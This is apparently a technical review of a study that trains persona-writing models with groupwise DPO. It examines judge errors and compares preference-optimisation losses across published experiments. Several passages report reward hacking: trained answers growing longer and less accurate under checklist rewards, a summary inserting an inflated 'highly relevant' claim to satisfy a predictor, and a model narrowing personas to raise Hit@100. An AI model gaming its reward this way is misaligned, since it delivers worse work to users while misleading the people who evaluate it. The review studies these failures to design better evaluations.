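Using GPT-5.1 for the test removes errors peculiar to Qwen3-30B. Those errors may matter, since Choi and colleagues chose that judge after inspecting a small set of its ratings. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared possible training judges with a panel of three frontier models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, apparently the same model, marked a criterion as met when most of the panel marked it as unmet in 37% of its judgements on medical questions and 31% on science questions. The persona prompts tell the judge to be severe, so it may be stricter with them. If it isn't, many scores will bunch near the top, and standardising them will magnify the small differences between them.

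Changing the judge does not remove errors that judges share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge model tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect is strongest for models from the judge's own company. That should have helped GPT-5.1 and gpt-oss-120b in the persona test, so this bias probably does not explain the trained model's lead over them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of judge.

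A new judge also cannot compensate for criteria that leave something out. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on checklists for medical answers, using a judge that agreed with a panel 92% of the time. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklists, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without them, mainly because the trained model's answers had become longer, less relevant and less accurate. Persona models are unlikely to fail in the same way, because those checklists mostly reward including content, whereas the truthfulness score penalises unsupported claims. Their personas could instead become narrow or merely restate the log, and GPT-5.1 would not detect this if it applied the same criteria.

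Hit@100 is a more independent check because it uses later behaviour and no judge, but it isn't fully independent of the reward. Both average over a user's personas, so a model can raise Hit@100 by writing only about the interests that are easiest to predict. Counting a user as a success when any persona scores a hit, and reporting coverage alongside, would expose this. The cohesion reward and the ranking also both use embeddings, possibly from the same embedding model.

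No person rated the personas, but a related study at LinkedIn did include human ratings. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to summarise job seekers, using on-policy training and a reward based on how well a larger model could predict job applications from the summary. Twenty LinkedIn employees rated the summaries of themselves, giving average scores of 4.0 out of 5 for content and 4.05 for factual accuracy. In a two-week trial on the live site, the summaries raised job applications by 1.2% compared with hand-crafted features. The survey was small and included no summaries from the untrained model, but the employees knew whether the descriptions of them were true, which a judge cannot know from reading a log.

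Arora and colleagues also show that a reward based on prediction has weaknesses. Without a length limit, their summaries quickly grew longer. When they rewarded the predictor's confidence, one summary included the claim that the person was "highly relevant" to any job in their field. Scoring the text itself, as Choi and colleagues do, guards against such claims.

### Comparisons the study leaves out

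The experiments show that the whole procedure works on this task, and the results for four base models make a fluke unlikely. They provide much less evidence about the loss. Neither the main text nor the appendix compares groupwise DPO with pairwise DPO, with on-policy training, or with sampling eight outputs from the untrained model and keeping the best. Choi and colleagues cite *LettinGo* but did not run it as a baseline. Every trained model used the same loss, with groups of four and a β of 0.5, so any method that trained on the same scored outputs might have produced similar gains.

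## Whether the gain comes from more candidates or from graded scores

Unlike pairwise DPO, groupwise DPO compares more than two outputs at a time, and its target depends on how far apart their scores are. The persona experiments can't separate the effects of these two changes, but other studies varied one or the other, mostly in 2024 and on models that are now old.

### Four kinds of loss

Several methods still train on pairs but also use the gap d between the two outputs' scores. The standard DPO loss is −log sigmoid(D), where D is β times the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected outputs. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract from D an offset that grows with d, usually log d. Geometric averaging with soft labels multiplies D by 2s − 1, where s is the estimated probability that the preferred output is better.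 Reward-model distillation, a 2025 method, drops the sigmoid and fits D to d directly.

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes D up at the start of training, for two pairs from the worked example. For geometric averaging, s is sigmoid(d/0.1).

| Loss | Formula | Scores 0.80 and 0.70 | Scores 0.80 and 0.30 | Where the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log sigmoid(D) | 0.50 | 0.50 | Nowhere |
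| DPO with an offset | −log sigmoid(D − log d) | 0.09 | 0.33 | Nowhere |
| Geometric averaging | −log sigmoid((2s − 1) · D) | 0.23 | 0.49 | Nowhere |
| Reward-model distillation | (D − d)² | 0.20 | 1.00 | At D = d |

All three graded losses push harder on the pair with the wider gap, but only distillation also sets a final value for D.

Other methods enlarge the group and ignore the gaps. The simplest sums the DPO loss over all pairs. The Plackett–Luce loss treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the candidates, then the best of those left, and so on:

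loss = −Σₖ log [exp(βΔ₍ₖ₎) / Σⱼ≥ₖ exp(βΔ₍ⱼ₎)]

where Δ₍ₖ₎ is the log-ratio of the candidate ranked k-th. The set-based losses that Leng and colleagues compare (All-Pairs, Margin, Softmax and MPO) need only a division into good and bad outputs.

The last kind uses both a group and the gaps. InfoNCA and groupwise DPO do so through a softmax target. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, instead weight each pair in the all-pairs loss. Their method, LiPO-λ, borrows a loss from research on search engines, where the task is to rank documents for a query. The weight on the pair i, j is

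|2^ψᵢ − 2^ψⱼ| · |1/log(1 + τᵢ) − 1/log(1 + τⱼ)|

Here ψ is a candidate's score between 0 and 1, and τ is its current rank by log-ratio. The first factor grows with the score gap. The second is largest for pairs that involve the top position, where a ranking mistake matters most. If the policy ranks the four candidates in the worked example correctly, the pair of the best and worst candidates counts about 20 times as much as the pair of the middle two.

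| | Order only | Size of the score gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Two outputs | DPO; groupwise DPO with standardised rewards and G = 2 | DPO with an offset; geometric averaging; reward-model distillation |
| Larger group | DPO on all pairs; Plackett–Luce; All-Pairs, Margin, Softmax and unweighted MPO; InfoNCA with a very small α | Groupwise DPO; InfoNCA with a moderate α; LiPO-λ; MPO with deviation weights |

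Groupwise DPO and InfoNCA each appear in more than one cell. Groupwise DPO needs at least three candidates to use the gaps between scores, because standardising two scores leaves only their order. InfoNCA moves from one column to the other as its target temperature changes, so how to read its results depends on that temperature.

### Grading with the pair unchanged

Amini and colleagues come closest to testing grading alone, because their method and ordinary DPO train on the same pairs. In the first test, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using scores from a sentiment classifier. They trained models with both methods at 14 values of β, sampled twice from each model, and plotted reward against KL divergence from the starting model. They then examined the Pareto front, the results that no other result beats on both measures. In the second test, they trained GPT-Neo 2.7B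 to avoid toxic language.

| Task | Training pairs | Share of the Pareto front from DPO with an offset |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 5,000 | 100% |
| Positive reviews | 7,500 | 66% |
| Positive reviews | 10,000 | 100% |
| Less toxicity | 8,000 | 100% |
| Less toxicity | 9,000 | 100% |
| Less toxicity | 10,000 | 57% |

Comparing whole fronts is a good design because a method can't win merely by moving the policy further. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO hardly reduced toxicity, while the offset cut it almost by half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well, so the score gaps may have made up for scarce data.

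The offset probably helped by giving less weight to near-ties. The sentiment scores run from 0 to 2, with negative reviews scoring at most 0.5 and positive ones at least 1.5. Two reviews with the same sentiment differ by at most 0.5, and the logarithm of that gap is negative, so the loss pushes such a pair apart less strongly than DPO does. At the start of training, the weight on a pair with score gap d is d/(1 + d), which is at most a third for two reviews of the same sentiment and between a half and two thirds for opposite ones. Amini and colleagues also tried the plain gap as an offset. It still beat DPO, but it reached a reward of 0.8 only at a KL divergence of about 1, compared with 0.4 for the logarithm.

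The same classifiers supplied the scores and judged the results, which suits a method that follows scores closely. On a task with human scores, the advantage was smaller. Amini and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using quality ratings on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 then compared the two methods' summaries of 100 posts at five sampling temperatures. The offset version won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so only the 62% is more than two standard errors from 50%.

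### More candidates without grading

Leng and colleagues varied the number of candidates but did not train on graded scores. They scored the responses to each prompt with the reward model Skywork, put the top-scoring ones in the good set and the bottom-scoring ones in the bad set, and then discarded the scores. They trained the two smaller models on groups of 16 and the largest on groups of eight.

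"Groupwise Direct Preference Optimisation with Graded Reward Scores" includes two baselines: DPO on a random good–bad pair, and a stronger one that pairs the highest-scored response with the lowest. The table gives the average over 15 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, programming and instruction following (13 for Gemma). Every preference loss included the likelihood term on good outputs.

| Training | Gemma 3 4B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
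|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| Supervised, good responses only | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 |
| DPO, random pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO, best against worst | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| Margin | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| MPO | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 |
| All-Pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |
| Softmax | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 |

Groups beat random pairs on both Olmo models, but on Gemma the random pair ties with the best group loss, so the results only partly support Leng and colleagues' conclusion that groups consistently beat single pairs. On the Olmo models, two well-chosen responses are enough to get more than half of the apparent benefit of groups. All-Pairs leads the random pair by 3.5 points on Olmo 7B, and pairing the best response with the worst recovers 2.0 of them. On the 32B model, the same pairing recovers 1.9 of 3.1 points, which puts it level with Softmax and ahead of Margin.

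The pairwise baselines might also have done better with a lower β. In the β sweep on Olmo 7B, random-pair DPO did best at the lowest value tested, 2, and the best-against-worst runs used only that value. But All-Pairs also did best at 2, so a lower β might have helped it too.

The runs with different group sizes give a cleaner view. With one good and one bad response, all four group losses are identical to DPO, so DPO at the same β gives the starting point for each curve. These are Olmo 7B's averages at the last training step:

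| Responses per prompt | Margin, β = 15 | MPO, β = 5 | All-Pairs, β = 2 | Softmax, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.0 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| 4 | 45.4 | 49.4 | 50.4 | 50.9 |
| 8 | 49.6 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 |
| 16 | 50.7 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 50.0 |

All four improve as the number of responses increases to eight, and three continue to improve up to 16, with smaller gains towards the end. Part of the rise for Margin and MPO comes from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where accuracy jumps from about 50 to above 70, perhaps because the model starts giving answers in the expected format. All-Pairs has no such jump. Its gain beyond four responses is entirely in mathematics, where the average rises from 47.9 to 52.2 while the other benchmarks stay level.

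For All-Pairs, there is a simple statistical reason to expect this. The gradient from one random good–bad pair is a noisy estimate of the average gradient over all such pairs, and All-Pairs computes that average exactly. The expected gradient is the same, and the variance splits into two parts:

variance with one pair = variance with All-Pairs + variance from the choice of pair

All-Pairs removes the second part. In Leng and colleagues' runs, its gradients were indeed smaller and steadier. But averaging over more updates also reduces noise, and a run with 16 responses per prompt processes eight times as much text per step as a run with two. A pairwise run that lasted as long as the group run and kept drawing fresh pairs from the same groups would show how much of the benefit comes from more computation.

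The on-policy experiment used no graded scores, because each answer to a maths problem was either right or wrong. Qwen3-4B-Base generated eight answers per problem and trained on them for 100 steps. Its average on six maths benchmarks reached 45.7 with pairwise DPO and between 46.6 and 47.6 with the group losses, all with β = 5. Groups can therefore help without graded scores, although the gain here was only one or two points.

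### What InfoNCA tested

Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, which has four rated responses per prompt. Besides DPO on a single pair, they tried two ways of using all four responses in the DPO loss. AlpacaEval scores are win rates in per cent, and the last column shows the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the model to the single-pair DPO model.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Preferred to DPO |
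|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against one random other | 7.34 | 90.6 | – |
| DPO, best against each of the other three | 7.22 | 91.6 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.4 | 56.9 |

InfoNCA did best on both automatic benchmarks. It also stayed slightly closer to the starting model than DPO did, with a KL divergence of 0.47 against 0.53, so its better results didn't come from moving further from that model. But people liked the model trained on pairs of the best response and each of the others at least as much as the InfoNCA model.

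The other experiment kept the best response for each prompt and varied how many of the others accompanied it:

| Responses per prompt | InfoNCA, MT-Bench | InfoNCA, AlpacaEval | NCA, MT-Bench | NCA, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.38 | 90.7 | 7.32 | 89.9 |
| 3 | 7.59 | 90.2 | 7.33 | 90.3 |
| 4 | 7.63 | 92.4 | 7.52 | 90.3 |

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that suboptimal responses are useful in training, contrary to the common view that only the quality of the best response matters. The trend fits their claim, but the increases are small. With AlpacaEval's 805 questions, a win rate near 91% has a standard error of about one point, so InfoNCA's rise from 90.7 to 92.4 could be chance.

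Neither experiment provides much evidence about grading, because the default α makes InfoNCA's targets nearly one-hot. InfoNCA therefore in effect contrasts the winner with the rest, so its comparison with DPO belongs with the results for ungraded group losses and gives some support to using more candidates.

### A softmax loss that did badly

LiPO contains the most discouraging result for softmax targets. Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, and had a larger reward model estimate which response in each pair was better. A response's score ψ was its average probability of winning. They then trained on the same responses with different losses, all at β = 0.05. The table gives win rates against each dataset's reference texts, as judged by the reward model and by PaLM 2, a language model that played no part in training.

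| Loss | Reddit summaries: reward model | Reddit summaries: PaLM 2 | Dialogue: reward model | Dialogue: PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax target | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
| DPO on all pairs | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| Plackett–Luce | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the kind of label. In their account, softmax losses work best when labels are sparse, as with clicks on search results, where most documents get no clicks. But a language model's responses are all plausible, so each gets a substantial score.

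They describe this loss as equivalent to Chen and colleagues' method, but the LiPO version computes its labels differently, dividing each ψ by the sum of all eight without taking exponentials first. Since every comparison has one winner, the average ψ is always one half and the sum is always 4. Even a response certain to beat all seven others has a ψ of only 0.94 and a target share of 0.23, compared with 0.125 for an even share. With the same evenly spaced scores, groupwise DPO would give that response a target share of 0.36, and InfoNCA at its default temperature would give it a share of nearly 1.

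Even with the flat target, this loss begins by pushing the candidates in the same proportions as DPO on all pairs, if the reward model is certain of every comparison. Those proportions depend on how many comparisons each candidate wins and loses. The difference must then emerge later, as the softmax loss slows down near its soft target and the pairwise loss keeps pushing. A smaller β or a sharper target would have let the policy move further, but Liu and colleagues tried neither. Their result is therefore evidence against one very soft target at one β, and provides little evidence about a softmax of standardised scores.

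The comparison between LiPO-λ and DPO on all pairs is more informative, because the two losses differ only in their weights. When the reward model is used for evaluation, LiPO-λ's lead is larger than the uncertainty. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the lead is clear on dialogue but within the margin of error on summaries. Human raters chose LiPO-λ's summary as the best of three in 40% of cases, against 19% for DPO and 16% for Plackett–Luce. They chose its dialogue answer in 27% of cases, against 20% for each of the others.

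Score gaps account for only part of this lead, since the weights also depend on the policy's current ranking. Replacing either factor with a constant gave worse results on both datasets. On a third dataset, people had ranked three responses per prompt without scoring them, so every prompt had the same three labels. LiPO-λ still came first, with 27.1% against 25.5% for DPO, a difference of two or three prompts out of 155.

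Larger groups helped most of the losses in LiPO too, but only LiPO-λ kept improving as the group grew to eight candidates.

### MPO and its two sets of weights

Gupta and colleagues ran graded and ungraded versions of their own method, alongside InfoNCA. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt. MPO accepted the responses that scored above the mean for their prompt and rejected the others. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard.

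| Loss | Mistral: AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral: Arena-Hard | Llama: AlpacaEval 2 | Llama: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on one pair | 16.6 | 12.7 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| DPO on all pairs | 14.9 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 13.7 |
| InfoNCA | 14.8 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 14.8 |
| MPO, one accepted response | 15.2 | 10.1 | 17.3 | 15.9 |
| MPO | 18.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| MPO with deviation weights | 20.3 | 12.8 | 20.1 | 18.5 |

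InfoNCA does worse here than training on a single pair, the reverse of Chen and colleagues' finding. It scores close to MPO with one accepted response, as expected if it ran at its default temperature. The MPO loss with one accepted response is the negative logarithm of that response's predicted share, and the InfoNCA loss becomes the same as α approaches zero. Both losses penalise a close second as heavily as the worst response, which may hurt results considerably when there are only four responses.

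The all-pairs result is compatible with that of Leng and colleagues, whose All-Pairs loss was the best on both Olmo models, because their loss compares only good responses with bad ones, taken from opposite ends of the ranking. DPO on all six pairs also compares first with second and third with fourth, where a scorer is most likely to be wrong. It did poorly in Chen and colleagues' human comparison as well. More candidates seem to help when the loss leaves out doubtful comparisons or gives them less weight, and even a crude division into two sets leaves out some of them.

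Adding deviation weights to MPO tests grading within a group. The weighted loss adds a bonus to each candidate's βΔ before the softmax. In the main text, the bonus is a constant times the absolute distance between the candidate's score and the mean. An appendix uses the signed distance instead, which is negative for candidates below the mean. The two definitions behave very differently. The table gives the gradient coefficients at the start of training for the worked example, with the constant set to 5. A negative coefficient raises a candidate's probability.

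| Bonus | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Absolute distance | −0.35 | −0.21 | +0.10 | +0.46 |
| Signed distance | −0.14 | −0.08 | +0.18 | +0.04 |

With absolute distances, the loss pushes hardest on the best and worst candidates, much as groupwise DPO does. With signed distances, it pushes an average candidate down four times as hard as the worst one. This happens because the signed loss treats the bonus as progress the policy has already made, so it puts little weight on the candidates that differ most. For two outputs, the absolute version reduces to DPO, while the signed version becomes DPO with an offset of the wrong sign. Both versions use the size of the gaps, but only the absolute version does so as Gupta and colleagues intend.

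The weights raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 1.9 points on Mistral and 1.7 on Llama, and left Arena-Hard results about the same. When the models generated their own responses, the gains on AlpacaEval 2 were 1.3 and 3.1 points. These gains are encouraging but modest, given that a single win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is uncertain by a point or more. They support grading only if the experiments used absolute distances.

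Gupta and colleagues also found that going from two to eight responses per prompt steadily improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct under MPO. On Mistral-7B, MPO stayed ahead of DPO when both had the same training time, and it had a higher length-controlled win rate with a quarter of the prompts than DPO had with half. The Mistral results make it less likely that groups help only because they use more computation. The paper reports larger leads over DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, such as 46.2 against 32.6 on Arena-Hard, but these are weaker evidence because the DPO figures come from an earlier paper, not from training on the same scored responses.

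### Weighing the two factors

The case for more candidates is stronger than the case for graded scores. It rests on results from several losses, models of up to 32 billion parameters, and tasks that had no graded scores. The main reservation is that a baseline using a random pair of candidates is easy to beat, while one using the best and worst candidates is much harder.

Groupwise DPO may be closer to the stronger baseline, DPO on the best and worst candidates, than its formula suggests. In the worked example, most of its first update falls on those two candidates. Its gradient coefficients have a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the baseline's, compared with 0.86 for All-Pairs and 0.85 for a one-hot target. On a group like this one, grading mostly restores the emphasis on the extremes that the ungraded group losses reduce. The resemblance weakens when the middle candidates are nearly as good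 as the best. With three equally good candidates and one poor one, the similarity to single-pair DPO falls to 0.82, because the graded target raises all three good candidates.

Several methods show a gain from grading, but all of them use the score gaps to weight comparisons. The offset with a logarithm, the LiPO-λ weights and the MPO bonus each make wide gaps count for more and near-ties for less. None of these losses has a soft target that sets where the policy should stop. In the two studies of softmax targets, Chen and colleagues' default was nearly one-hot and the LiPO version was nearly flat. Choi and colleagues use a target between these extremes, which none of these comparisons covers.

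Standardising the scores makes it riskier to assume that the positive results carry over to groupwise DPO. A score difference of 0.001 has almost no effect in Amini and colleagues' offset or in LiPO-λ, but groupwise DPO would magnify it if the rest of the group were equally close together. Information about which comparisons to trust seems to have helped the other methods, and dividing by the standard deviation removes part of that information.

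### The missing experiment

A direct test would keep the pool, the groups of four and the cross-entropy loss, and change only the target. Simply comparing the graded target with a one-hot one would not be enough, since the two differ in sharpness and in how they treat the second-best candidate as well as in their use of the gaps. Four targets would separate these effects:

| Target | Shares in the worked example | Information from the scores |
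|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1, 0, 0, 0 | Which candidate is best |
| Top half | 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | Which two are better |
| Fixed shares by rank | The same four shares in every group | The full order |
| Graded | 0.50, 0.29, 0.17, 0.03 | The order and the relative gaps |

The fixed share for each rank (best candidate, second-best and so on) should be the graded target's average share at that rank over all training groups. The third and fourth runs would then have the same average shares and differ only in whether the target depends on the score gaps within each group. A fifth run with a softmax of raw scores, at a temperature tuned on validation data, would show whether standardising discards useful information.

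Each target needs its own search over β and the learning rate, with the same number of trials. A shared β would favour one target by accident, because the loss keeps pushing the policy further under a one-hot target but has a finite optimum under a soft one. All runs should use the same protection against falling likelihood. The comparison should also use several random seeds and be made at equal KL divergence, as in the proposed test of fresh samples.

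To measure the effect of more candidates, the experiment also needs a pairwise DPO run on the best and worst of the same four candidates. This run should get twice as many updates so that it processes as many outputs as the others. If pairwise DPO matched the graded target, the two middle candidates would have contributed little. If the three rank-based targets beat pairwise DPO and tied with the graded target, the gain would come from the extra candidates rather than the score gaps.

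Training at the scale of the persona study would take little compute, because all the runs could reuse one pool of outputs and scores. But the test set would need more users than the 300 in Choi and colleagues' test set. If the difference between two models' Hit@100 on the same user has a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting an average difference of 0.02 at three standard errors would take about 2,000 users.
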